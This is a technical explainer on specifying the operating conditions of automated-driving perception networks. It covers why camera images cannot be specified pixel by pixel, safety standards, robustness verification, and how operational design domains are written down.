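# Specifying automated driving by its conditions when camera images cannot be specified pixel by pixel

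## Background: what a driving system sees and what its developers can describe

An automated vehicle uses hardware and software to do some or all of the steering, braking and monitoring of the road. Much of the monitoring is done by cameras and by neural networks that detect objects, lanes and free space in the camera images. This part of the system is called the perception function. Its developers have to state which conditions it must handle, because this determines what data they record and what they test. They describe these conditions in words and values, such as urban streets, rain, night and cyclists. But the network receives each image as millions of numbers, and nobody can specify in those numbers which images it must interpret correctly.

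Engineers at Bosch, the German automotive supplier, have proposed a way to work with the gap between what a driving system sees and what its developers can describe. Developers describe the conditions coarsely, use that description to decide where and when to record, and let the finer details vary as they do in the world. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) set out an early version in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) made it a separate claim in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.

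### One pedestrian, step by step

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb at an urban intersection, at dusk, in the rain, while an automated car approaches at 30 km/h.

Light from the street lamps, the wet asphalt and a pedestrian's coat reaches the car's front camera, which converts it into numbers. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has three values per pixel, or 6,220,800 numbers in total, and a camera might deliver 25 such images a second. The pedestrian appears in each image as some thousands of numbers that differ a little from their neighbours, and no single number means "pedestrian".

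These numbers go into a deep neural network, a function built from many layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. In object detection, the network outputs bounding boxes, rectangles around the objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence value. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading the confidence value as the probability of being right, although it looks like one. In semantic segmentation, another common task, the network assigns a class to every pixel. With *n* pixels, *k* values per pixel and *c* classes, the network is a function from *nk* numbers to *nc* numbers. Abrecht and colleagues call the space of such functions too vast to comprehend or to analyse exhaustively.

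The rest of the system works with the boxes. Tracking software links them from one image to the next, fusion software may compare them with radar, and a planner estimates where the woman will be in a second or two and triggers the brakes. Willers and colleagues point out that when a car is travelling at 30 km/h, failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away has almost no effect on safety. Missing a nearby pedestrian in a single image often has little effect too, since tracking software can be designed on the assumption that people do not vanish within milliseconds. Several misses in a row are more serious. At 25 images a second, the car travels a third of a metre per image, so it covers more than three metres during ten misses.

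The planner therefore has only the perception function's version of the woman to work with. ISO 21448, an international standard for driving functions that can cause harm even when nothing is broken, calls a vehicle's perception of a scene an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth" (ISO, 2022).

### Training, testing and the assumption underneath

No programmer writes the rule by which the network finds her. Willers and colleagues give this as the reason for using deep learning at all: people cannot specify a pedestrian's possible appearances well enough for a rule-based algorithm to recognise every one. Developers use supervised training instead. They record images, and annotators mark the correct answer in each, here by drawing the boxes. The result is a dataset of *N* pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its annotation.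 A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's output $f(x_i)$ lies from $y_i$, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

An average of this kind gives every image the same weight. A standard loss also treats mistaking a person for road the same as mistaking a bus for a truck, though the first is more dangerous. Developers can weight errors by severity, but they have to choose the weights.

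A large network can reach a low loss on its training images and still fail on new ones. Developers therefore measure performance on a separate test set, and usually keep a validation set for choices they make during development. According to statistical learning theory, the test result carries over to the road only if the training images, the test images and the images the car later records are all independent samples from the same fixed distribution. Such samples are called i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed".

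In driving, each part of that condition is hard to meet. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the test partly measures memory. In Cityscapes, a well-known dataset of street scenes, every city belongs to only one of the sets. Images recorded with a different camera from the one in the finished car no longer come from the same distribution. The world also changes, and Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody had foreseen and which many detection datasets lack. A detector would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and a planner that therefore expects walking pace will be wrong about where the rider is a second later. Distribution shift is the general name for such differences between development data and the data met in operation.

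### The operational design domain

The i.i.d. condition refers to the conditions in which the car will drive, so somebody has to state them. They are usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. The standard definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

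One of SAE International's examples of an operational design domain (ODD) limits a vehicle to a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A brief change in conditions does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. In another SAE example, a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines comes to a short stretch where they are obscured. It continues by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When the lines are later obscured for longer, the feature prompts the user to take over.

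ISO 21448 defines the operational design domain (ODD) more briefly and attaches four notes to the definition. One extends the ODD to conditions of the driving system itself, such as the vehicle's speed and the capabilities of its sensors. Another defines "designed" as "specified". On that reading, people write the ODD and can leave conditions out of it.

The ODD for the example car might specify public streets in one city, speeds up to 50 km/h, day and night, dry or wet road surfaces, and no snow. Each entry is an ODD attribute, a named property with its permitted values. Published taxonomies include lists of these attributes.

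### Two distributions

A list like this shows which conditions belong to the ODD, but not how often they occur. "Dry or wet" describes both a city where it rains twice a year and one where it rains every other day. This difference matters for statistics, so Abrecht and colleagues introduce the *ODD distribution*, written $\mathcal{O}_{\mathcal{W}}$, where $\mathcal{W}$ is a set of properties of the world. It describes how often each combination of ODD attribute values occurs where the vehicle will drive. In this distribution, a wheelchair user crossing at dusk in the rain has a much lower frequency than an adult crossing on foot in the same conditions.

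Their other distribution, the *sensor data distribution*, describes the data that a sensor *k* delivers. It is written $\mathcal{S}^{k}_{(\mathcal{X},\mathcal{Y}|\mathcal{W})}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ stands for the possible inputs, such as pixel values, and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the labels. The bar means "given", so the distribution depends on the properties of the world as well as on the sensor. Even if the world is fixed at "dusk, rain, one adult crossing from the right", an enormous variety of images remains possible, because the adult's coat and the reflections in the puddles can differ, and there may be a drop of water on the lens.

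In ordinary probability notation the two fit together like this (Abrecht and colleagues do not write out the sum, but it follows from their definitions):

$$p_k(x, y) = \sum_{w} p(w)\; p_k(x, y \mid w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the frequency of condition *w* in the ODD distribution, and $p_k(x, y \mid w)$ is the probability that sensor *k* produces reading *x*, with correct label *y*, under that condition. The left-hand side describes the data the network receives on the road, together with the correct labels. If the manufacturer changes the camera, or the camera ages, $p_k(x, y \mid w)$ changes but $p(w)$ does not. If scooters appear in the city, $p(w)$ changes, and so do the images. A camera and a laser scanner on the same car produce very different data but share the same $p(w)$.

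Engineers plan with *w*, describing a difficult scene by its lighting, objects and behaviour, which Willers and colleagues call the semantic level. Training happens at the data level, where the network learns correlations between pixel values and boxes. Nobody has the full distribution at either level. Developers have only the samples they collected, which may differ systematically from the streets they are supposed to represent.

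### How a gap in training becomes a car that does not stop

A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as failed hardware and software bugs. ISO 21448 covers cases such as the car not braking for the woman even though the camera and the computer work exactly as built. ISO describes such cases as a chain of causes, which Abrecht and colleagues illustrate with a road sign.

Suppose a sign requires drivers to stop, but a network's training data contained no similar sign. Abrecht and colleagues call this gap in the training data a *safety concern*, their term for the source of a weakness. The weakness is the network's inability to recognise such signs, which ISO calls a *functional insufficiency*. The car's encounter with such a sign is the *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. The network's failure to recognise the sign is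 then an *output insufficiency*, a wrong result from one element of the system. If the car drives on where it should have stopped, that is *hazardous behaviour* by the car as a whole.

The sequence does not always run to the end. A network may classify a sign correctly even though it has never seen one like it, or it may confuse the sign with another that also requires stopping, so the car still stops. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists "ghost" objects, which the system detects although they are not there, alongside missed ones. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

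Abrecht and colleagues argue for tracing the causes of missed stop signs rather than just counting them, because the same output error can have different sources that need different remedies. In another of their examples, the network misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a pattern made to mislead it. Collecting images of more kinds of stop sign would do little to prevent this error.

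ISO divides functional insufficiencies into performance insufficiencies, such as a sensor's limited range, and insufficiencies of specification. Its example of the latter is also a road sign, an uncommon one that the system cannot handle because the specification does not mention it. Abrecht and colleagues treat their unfamiliar sign as a gap in the training data. With a trained network, a gap in the specification and a gap in the data can easily be the same mistake, since developers who collect data according to a written description have no reason to look for a sign that the description omits.

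### The claim and where it came from

Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns in 2020, the first of which was "Data distribution is not a good approximation of real world". They wrote that the distribution that matters is the one at the level of the data, which is high-dimensional and unintuitive. People can approach it only from the semantic level, through factors such as daylight, weather and the appearance of objects, and they will probably miss some. The same entry also covered over-represented conditions and differences in how the sensors are mounted on the vehicle.

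The revised list of 2024 has fourteen concerns, and the broad one from 2020 is the only entry that its authors broke into several. It became four:

- "highly limited specifiability" of the ODD: nobody can describe the operating conditions in arbitrary detail;
- insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD: a finite set of recordings misses parts of the world or contains too little of them, rare events above all;
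- susceptibility to data biases: imbalances in the data, such as few wheelchair users among many walking pedestrians, affect how the network performs;
- domain mismatch: the development data come from another region or another camera, or from a simulator, and differ from what the car will meet.

The split also changed how the problem was classified. In 2020, the limits on what developers can describe were a caveat within a concern about data. In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues count them among the concerns of the "open-world context", which apply to any component of an automated driving system, whether or not it uses deep learning.

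Abrecht and colleagues conclude that detailed specification is impossible at the level of pixels, where the possible combinations are practically infinite, and that people can describe the ODD distribution only roughly and only at the semantic level. In their view, the ODD can still guide the data acquisition strategy, and recording in many real situations and conditions should then capture the "unspecified random lower-level details". For the intersection, developers would plan to record pedestrians at dusk in the rain, but would let details such as coats and puddles vary without specifying them.

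Neither paper tests this experimentally. The 2024 list came from discussions among safety experts, and the case for limited specifiability rests on an argument about a single intersection. That seems enough to show that camera images cannot be specified pixel by pixel, which is close to a matter of counting. The claim that developers can specify driving conditions instead needs more support, because it depends on whether real recordings contain the right details in enough variety.

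Abrecht and colleagues also limit where the claim applies. They consider only supervised perception networks without recurrence or a feedback loop, including variants that learn partly from unannotated data. They assume that the system gains no new type of sensor and that people use it as intended, so a highway vehicle on a mountain road is out of scope. They exclude end-to-end driving, in which training covers the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions, because it brings further ways of learning and further problems. An end-to-end system need not produce a box around the woman, so there may be nothing to compare with an annotator's box.

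## Why a specification in pixels fails

### What counting rules out

Cameras commonly store each number in an image as one of 256 brightness levels. With the example car's 6,220,800 numbers per image, the number of possible images is

$$256^{6{,}220{,}800} \approx 10^{14{,}981{,}179}$$

The number of possible images is a one followed by about 15 million zeros. Nearly all of them are coloured noise that no camera will ever record on a street, but the rest are still far too many to list with the correct answer for each. A camera running for 10,000 years at 25 images a second would record only about $8 \times 10^{12}$ images.

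Such numbers alone do not establish the claim of Abrecht and colleagues that detailed specification in pixels is impossible, because a specification does not have to be a list. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, and nobody lists them, since "the output is the sum" covers them all. Large sets of images can have short definitions too. Take one photograph $\bar{x}$ and let each of its values rise or fall by at most one brightness step. Each value then has up to three options, which gives up to $3^{6{,}220{,}800}$ images, or about $10^{3\text{ million}}$. One line of mathematics specifies every one of them:

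$$|x_i - \bar{x}_i| \le 1 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 6{,}220{,}800$$

A more careful counting argument shows that almost every set of images has no definition much shorter than $M$ bits, where $M$ is the number of possible images, the number with 15 million zeros. There are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ texts of at most $L$ bits, so they can define fewer than $2^{L+1}$ of the $2^M$ sets of images, which is a tiny fraction unless $L$ is close to $M$.

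But the images that show a pedestrian have a common cause, light reflected from people, so they are not a random set. Trained detectors whose weights fit on a memory card already separate them from other images fairly well. We therefore cannot determine by counting whether this set has a usable definition, and the case against pixel-level specification needs a different argument.

### No rule for "pedestrian"

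Nobody has found a rule over pixel values that picks out the images containing a pedestrian. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD worked out what this means for safety engineering. They wrote the paper soon after ISO 26262 first appeared in November 2011.

Spanfelner and colleagues compare camera-based driver assistance with an airbag. An airbag's developers replace the concept "accident" with an acceleration threshold. The threshold is too simple, and Spanfelner and colleagues cite a court case in which a pothole produced enough acceleration to open the airbag, and an accident followed. But the threshold determines whether the airbag opens for every possible input, so engineers can study it in advance and estimate where it will go wrong. Developers of object recognition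 have no such model. They have classified samples, perhaps thousands of hours of driving, but no specification for visual inputs outside those samples.

Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a curve-fitting example. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to points measured from a sine wave and gets a good fit. No choice of slope will turn the line into a sine wave, and the engineer cannot detect the mistake from the points alone. Testing the parts does not help either, because engineers can confirm that each artificial neuron computes what it should and still not know whether the whole network finds pedestrians.

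Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to write parts of the missing rule. They treat pedestrian recognition as a function from a pixel array to "yes" or "no" and look for two kinds of condition. A sufficient condition guarantees a "yes", and theirs is that the image contains an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing. A necessary condition must hold whenever the answer is "yes", and theirs is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Many real pedestrians meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, such as a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a parked van. Both conditions also hold only "with high likelihood". A mannequin in a shop window, for example, has all the required limbs, so Salay and Czarnecki suggest a separate rule about context to exclude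 it.

There is a deeper difficulty, which they call the grounding problem. In formal logic, the sufficient condition looks roughly like this:

$$\exists\, l, l', t, a, a', h \in I:\; \mathrm{Leg}(l) \wedge \mathrm{Leg}(l') \wedge \mathrm{Torso}(t) \wedge \mathrm{Arm}(a) \wedge \mathrm{Arm}(a') \wedge \mathrm{Head}(h) \wedge \mathrm{Connected}(\dots)$$

The formula is precise, but checking it against an array of pixels requires defining a leg, which is no easier in pixels than defining a pedestrian. The necessary condition is also hard to check because pixels have no scale in feet, and a nearby child can fill as many rows of the image as a distant bus.

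Definitions in words are also incomplete. WordNet, a lexical database of English, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot". Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *B-AIS*, point out that this leaves out people on roller skates and in wheelchairs, and does not specify clothing or posture. But a reader can notice that the sentence omits wheelchair users and add them, while nobody could find the same omission by reading a formula over six million brightness values.

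A trained network is technically a formula of that kind, but developers cannot use it as its own specification because every output would then be correct by definition.

Salay and Czarnecki checked which of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262 still work without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. By weight, about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods still work. This result generously assumes that people can read and understand the implementation, which is not true of a neural network.

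### What a rule would still leave open

Even a rule that settled which images show a pedestrian would not tell developers how often each image occurs on the road, and the statistical case for a test result depends on those frequencies. Developers cannot find them by counting, because practically every image in a dataset of a million photographs occurs exactly once. Counting would give each of those images a frequency of one in a million and every other image a frequency of zero. To estimate how often any other image occurs, developers have to assume something about which images resemble each other. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established method for mathematically modelling the range of real-world images a system might encounter.

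The sensor data distribution is specific to one camera, so the frequencies would also change with the lens, exposure setting or compression method. Turning the camera by even a fraction of a degree moves almost every edge in the image to different pixels. A specification in pixels would need revision after each such change, even if the change made no difference to pedestrians.

A pixel rule would also be of little use for planning. Even a formula that identified exactly the images the network must handle could sort images only after a drive. It would not help a team with a recording car choose between a tunnel at noon and a village at dusk. The team could make that choice from a description such as "more pedestrians at dusk in the rain". This obstacle would remain even if somebody solved all the others, and it is the one most relevant to the Bosch proposal to use a description of the conditions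 to plan recordings.

### Small changes around known images

Researchers who want mathematical guarantees have found ways to work close to the pixels without a general definition of a pedestrian. One is to start from an image that a person has already labelled and to specify what must happen around it. If $\bar{x}$ is a photograph of the woman stepping off the kerb and $f$ is a classifier, a *local robustness* specification reads:

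$$\text{if } \max_i |x_i - \bar{x}_i| \le \varepsilon, \text{ then } f(x) = f(\bar{x})$$

The answer must stay the same when each value changes by at most $\varepsilon$ brightness steps. With $\varepsilon = 1$, this requirement covers the $10^{3\text{ million}}$ images counted above.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats robustness as a standard formal verification problem, with a system, an environment in which it operates, and a specification of correct behaviour. The system is the network. For the photograph of the woman, the environment supplies every image within $\varepsilon$ of the photograph, and the specification is that the network gives the same answer for all of them.

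A verifier can check all these images without trying them one by one, by passing whole ranges of values through the network. For each layer, it computes bounds that are certain to contain every value the neurons could take. If the bounds on the final layer allow only the answer "pedestrian", the property holds for every image in the set. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier can split the set into smaller pieces and try again. The work grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of inputs that vary. In 2024, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* still listed the many dimensions of image input among the obstacles.

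The main limitation is that the proof covers only the neighbourhood of a known image, and faster verifiers would not change that. By the next image, the woman's outline falls on other pixels and many values have changed by far more than one step, so the new image lies outside the verified set. Covering all possible images with neighbourhoods of this size would take at least $10^{12\text{ million}}$ photographs. Most of these images are noise and do not matter, but even on ordinary streets the next image will practically never fall within one step of a stored one.

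Enlarging $\varepsilon$ does not solve this. A limit on each value separately allows any pattern of change up to that limit, including patterns that no weather or lens produces, but excludes a shadow that darkens half the road. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, make this objection about aircraft on runways. Earlier researchers had found sequences of noise that made a network steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway, but noise does not represent skid marks or changes in lighting.

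### Changes that people can see through

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) replace small arbitrary changes with larger realistic ones such as blur or frost. Enough frost hides any object, so they set a limit by experiment. If a change does not affect people's ability to recognise an object, it should not affect the network's ability either.

To choose the changes, they started with 50 image transformations from two software collections and compared them with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They kept those that could plausibly contribute to an accident and vary continuously in strength, then took one for each entry in the checklist. This left eight, which do not include rain: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

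The strength settings of the software are a poor scale for this purpose. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one hides it. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the *visual change* $\Delta_v$ between the original image and the altered one. They use an existing measure of image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and lower when it is worse:

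$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

They set $\Delta_v$ to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image.

About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant had to decide whether it showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge each image, which gave 80,000 judgements in the main experiment. They sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$ and found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, which was 0.84 for frost. A machine can check the resulting requirement that a network's accuracy on frosted images with $\Delta_v \le 0.84$ must be at least as high as on the originals. A second requirement,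 which needs no correct labels, concerns whether the network gives the same answer for the altered image as for the original, and its limit for frost is 0.91.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.57% of the original photographs correctly and 99.07% of the frosted ones. Changing the contrast caused the largest drop, from 99.36% to 91.33%, in a model for very small images. The failures did not surprise Hu and colleagues, since nobody had trained these models on images covering the whole range that people tolerate.

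Of the specifications close to the pixels, this one comes nearest to something a developer of driving systems could use today, because it covers changes that occur on the road and has a reason for its limits. But "no significant drop" depends on the number of participants: with fewer of them, the drop would become significant only at stronger frost, so the specification would permit more frost. The requirement also concerns average accuracy over many images, so a network can meet it and still miss a particular car in light frost. A local robustness proof covers far less variety but allows no exceptions within its range.

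The limits also depend on the kind of image. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. They expect that developers can reuse such limits for road images taken in the same region with cameras of the same resolution and quality. With other cameras, people would have to look at the images again.

Every test image still begins as a photograph, so added frost can cover a car but cannot add a wheelchair user who was not there. The method also relies on the semantic level at several points, since people label the cars and engineers decide which transformations matter. Hu and colleagues give every strength setting the same probability but acknowledge that this may be wrong for a given application, since heavy snow matters less to cars in the tropics. To correct the probabilities, developers would need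 to know where the cars will drive.

### A generator in place of a definition

Katz and colleagues instead made up for the missing definition by training a neural network to produce plausible images and then proving a property for every image it could produce. Their controller uses a camera on the right wing to steer a Cessna 208B as it taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. The camera images came from a flight simulator's reproduction of a 200-metre stretch of runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington state.

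The controller works with greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values. Even at this size, with 256 levels per value, there are about $10^{308}$ possible images, which is too many to list. Katz and colleagues point out that specifying the plausible ones directly would have required defining every image that looks like a runway.

What they could specify easily was the position of the aircraft. Two numbers describe it: the distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft and the runway. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images with known positions and trained a generator $G$ with them. It takes the position $s$ and two further numbers $z$, which stand for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view, and it returns an image. They then connected the generator to the controller $c$:

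$$\text{output} = c(G(s, z))$$

The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values. This matters because the verification method divides the space of positions into cells. With 128 intervals for each of the two position values, there are 16,384 cells. Splitting each pixel value into just two intervals would have given about $3 \times 10^{38}$ cells.

For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that could result from any image the generator could produce there. The equations of motion then gave all the cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step showed whether any path led off the runway. The calculation is conservative, so it either guarantees safety or is inconclusive. Katz and colleagues could guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across the runway's width if its initial heading error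 is reasonably small. In most cases without a guarantee, the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards. When it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results are strong, but they hold only for images the generator can produce. The verification tools could not handle the original generator, so Katz and colleagues made two simpler versions. One produced only views between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that version would have been mathematically correct but would not have covered a large part of the runway. They noticed the defect, used the other version, and measured how far each training image was from the closest image that generator could produce.

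That measurement relies on the training images representing the runway well. It also adds up differences between pixels, which Hu and colleagues consider a poor guide to what people see. On the road, a generator could leave out every distant pedestrian and still score well, because each one occupies very few pixels.

A colour image from the example car also has 48,600 times as many values as the runway image, and the scene is harder to describe. Two numbers describe the aircraft's position well enough for its task, but describing an intersection at dusk requires the positions and movements of everyone present, the layout of the junction, the lighting and the weather. A generator for such scenes would need all of these as inputs. In the notation of the two distributions, it would approximate $p_k(x \mid w)$, where developers supply the condition $w$ and the additional numbers $z$ stand for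 the unspecified details. The method that comes closest to specifying a set of realistic images therefore depends on a semantic description.

### How much a partial specification can do

Salay and Czarnecki accept that pedestrian recognition cannot be specified completely. They therefore adapt the requirement in ISO 26262 so that developers state the strongest partial specification of the behaviour they can find, and add requirements for the dataset to cover what it leaves open.

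A partial specification restricts the output without determining it for every input. The sufficient and necessary conditions for a pedestrian are examples. Another kind is an *invariant*, a change $g$ to the input that should leave the output of the function $F$ as it was:

$$F(g(I)) = F(I) \quad \text{for every image } I$$

Salay and Czarnecki mention changes of season, lighting and position in the image. They also allow rules about context, for instance that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road, and statistical knowledge, such as the distribution of people's heights. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues survey the field more widely and stress that verification is most meaningful when the specifications are good. In slides that cite the survey, Seshia lists further properties one can specify for a learned component,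 including monotonicity, which means the output may move in only one direction as a given input grows.

Engineers can use such rules to choose a type of network that tends to satisfy them, to penalise violations during training, and to check the outputs while the car is driving. If the perception function reports a pedestrian three metres tall, the software can recognise the error and respond, even though nobody knows the correct answer for that image.

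Spanfelner and colleagues accept the sample data as a partial specification, since it is the only one the software developers have. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set is no adequate substitute for a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete and may not be representative, whereas an invariant applies to infinitely many possible inputs. They are right that an invariant covers more inputs, but it can still be a weak constraint, as their own example illustrates.

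One suggested rule is that shifting an image one pixel to the right should not change whether it contains a pedestrian. But if black pixels fill the gap each time, an image 1,920 pixels wide is completely black after 1,920 shifts. A function that always obeys the rule must therefore give the same answer for every image. To repair the rule, developers have to add that the pedestrian remains in the picture, which requires knowing where she is. Lighting raises a similar problem, since enough dimming turns any scene black. The human limits of Hu and colleagues are one principled way to decide when such a rule stops applying.

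Even with sensible limits, a network can easily satisfy many of these rules without being able to detect pedestrians. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" is invariant to every change and passes any local robustness test. It meets every necessary condition, because such conditions apply only when the answer is "yes". Its accuracy is just as low on clear images as on frosted ones. In a small example of this kind from Hu and colleagues, a network classifies only a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness, yet still satisfies the requirement for correctness.

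Only a sufficient condition requires the network to detect a pedestrian, and for pedestrians, sufficient conditions are the ones with the grounding problem. Invariants and robustness requirements therefore need labelled examples, because they can only extend correct answers that already exist. For example, once an annotator has marked a pedestrian in a photograph, a good invariant extends that answer to many related images.

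Salay and Czarnecki see a specification language closer to images as one way around the grounding problem. They point to models that represent a body as a set of connected parts and search for it in the pixels. People can inspect such a model and see roughly what it will accept. But developers still have to train it partly on examples, so this approach reduces the grounding problem but doesn't eliminate it.

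### Which parts of "impossible" are proved

Nobody can list all camera images or test a network on each of them, and almost all sets of images have no short definition. A finite set of examples also cannot determine the correct answer for every other image without further assumptions, as the straight line fitted to a sine wave illustrates.

No such proof exists for pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki refer to evidence that people's everyday categories can't be completely defined by rules and need examples as well, which makes a neat definition over pixels unlikely. This judgement is empirical but well supported. It also depends on what counts as a specification. Salay and Czarnecki ask that a person be able to examine it and understand the limits of the set it describes. A formula with a hundred million terms might classify every image correctly and still fail this condition, because nobody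 could tell by reading it whether the set includes wheelchair users.

Other obstacles are practical and may shrink. Verifiers can become faster, people can judge more kinds of altered images, and a better generator could cover a street instead of 200 metres of runway. Developers might then specify details they now have to leave open, such as the pattern of reflections on wet asphalt. People would still have to say which scenes the generator should cover and which image changes matter, so a good description of the driving conditions would remain necessary and become more useful. Recording teams will also still need instructions that specify places, times of day and weather.

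## How operating conditions are written down

### Standards for attributes and files

A description such as "urban streets, day and night, no snow" is enough to send out a recording car, but two companies could still disagree about whether a ring road is urban or whether sleet is snow. Standards bodies have therefore developed a common vocabulary for ODDs and, more recently, a common file format.

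The vocabulary is in ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). Its first edition appeared in August 2023 and is still current. It applies mainly to vehicles of SAE levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves under limited conditions. The draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), arranges the attributes in a tree with three main branches:

- *scenery*, meaning everything that cannot move: zones, junctions, temporary structures and the drivable area, with its lanes, signs, edges and surface;
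- *environmental conditions*: temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, illumination and radio connectivity;
- *dynamic elements*: other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

A developer follows a branch as far as needed, for example from scenery to drivable area to surface, and then states the permitted values, such as dry and wet. The draft also has clauses on including conditions, excluding them, and making one condition depend on another.

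Older papers often cite PAS 1883, a British Standards Institution (BSI) document, for the list of attributes. The 2020 edition provided that list and influenced ISO 34503. The 2025 edition, BSI's *Operational design domain*, is a guide to applying the ISO standard. It adds examples and omits the superseded content. BSI also planned for it to cover additional attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users, according to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*.

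In April 2025, ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released OpenODD 1.0.0 (ASAM, 2025). The standard defines a data model and rules for writing an ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read.

Many researchers who design test scenarios use another scheme, the six-layer model. Its layers are the road network with its signs and signals, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. The first three roughly correspond to ISO's scenery. The model is meant to describe traffic situations, so its fourth layer also covers how road users move.

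An ODD normally leaves out such movements. ASAM explains in its OpenODD concept paper that a scenario adds the behaviour of road users to part of the ODD. The example car's ODD would include crossroads, rain and pedestrians, but the woman stepping off the kerb belongs in a scenario.

### Sets and statements

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines these terms with sets. Each attribute $A_i$ has a data type $\mathcal{D}_i$, the set of values it can take. The *operational domain* (OD) contains every combination of values:

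$$OD = \mathcal{D}_1 \times \mathcal{D}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{D}_n$$

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of combinations of operating conditions for which developers designed it. Shakeri considers "ODD taxonomy" a misnomer because the list of attributes describes the world and is the same for every vehicle.

An ODD can contain infinitely many combinations, but developers can specify it with a finite number of statements. A basic statement compares an attribute with a value, using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. Developers can negate statements and join them with "and". Shakeri's example is a system that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h:

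$$S_1: \text{road type} = \text{motorway}$$
$$S_2: \text{pedestrian present} = \text{false}$$
$$S_3: \text{speed} < 60 \text{ km/h}$$
$$\text{Spec} = S_1 \wedge S_2 \wedge S_3$$

The ODD consists of every combination of attribute values for which Spec is true. With three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and a yes-or-no value for pedestrians, there are six combinations, and only one satisfies the first two statements. To monitor the ODD while driving, the vehicle measures the current value of each attribute and evaluates the same formula.

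Shakeri's translation changes the meaning of the sentence in two places. "Up to 60 km/h" includes 60, but $S_3$ does not. More seriously, the sentence describes a road where pedestrians are *prohibited*, while $S_2$ requires that none be *present*. If a driver whose car has broken down walks along the hard shoulder, the automated vehicle is still within its ODD according to the sentence, and has to cope with him. According to the formula, the vehicle has left its ODD, and its developers could argue that the perception function never had to detect him.

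The small grammar can express "or" and "if" using only negation and conjunction. "Dry or wet" becomes $\neg(\neg\text{dry} \wedge \neg\text{wet})$. "If the road is wet, drive at no more than 40 km/h" becomes $\neg(\text{wet} \wedge \text{speed} > 40)$, which means that a wet road and a speed above 40 km/h must not occur together. Shakeri leaves rules about time, such as how long lane markings may be obscured, to future work.

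Developers also need a rule for attributes that the specification does not mention. Under Shakeri's *permissive* assumption, every value of such an attribute is allowed. If the example car's ODD does not mention trams, the car has to cope with them, whereas a *restrictive* rule would exclude them. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, but requires every ODD to classify each value on its list as either inside or outside the ODD.

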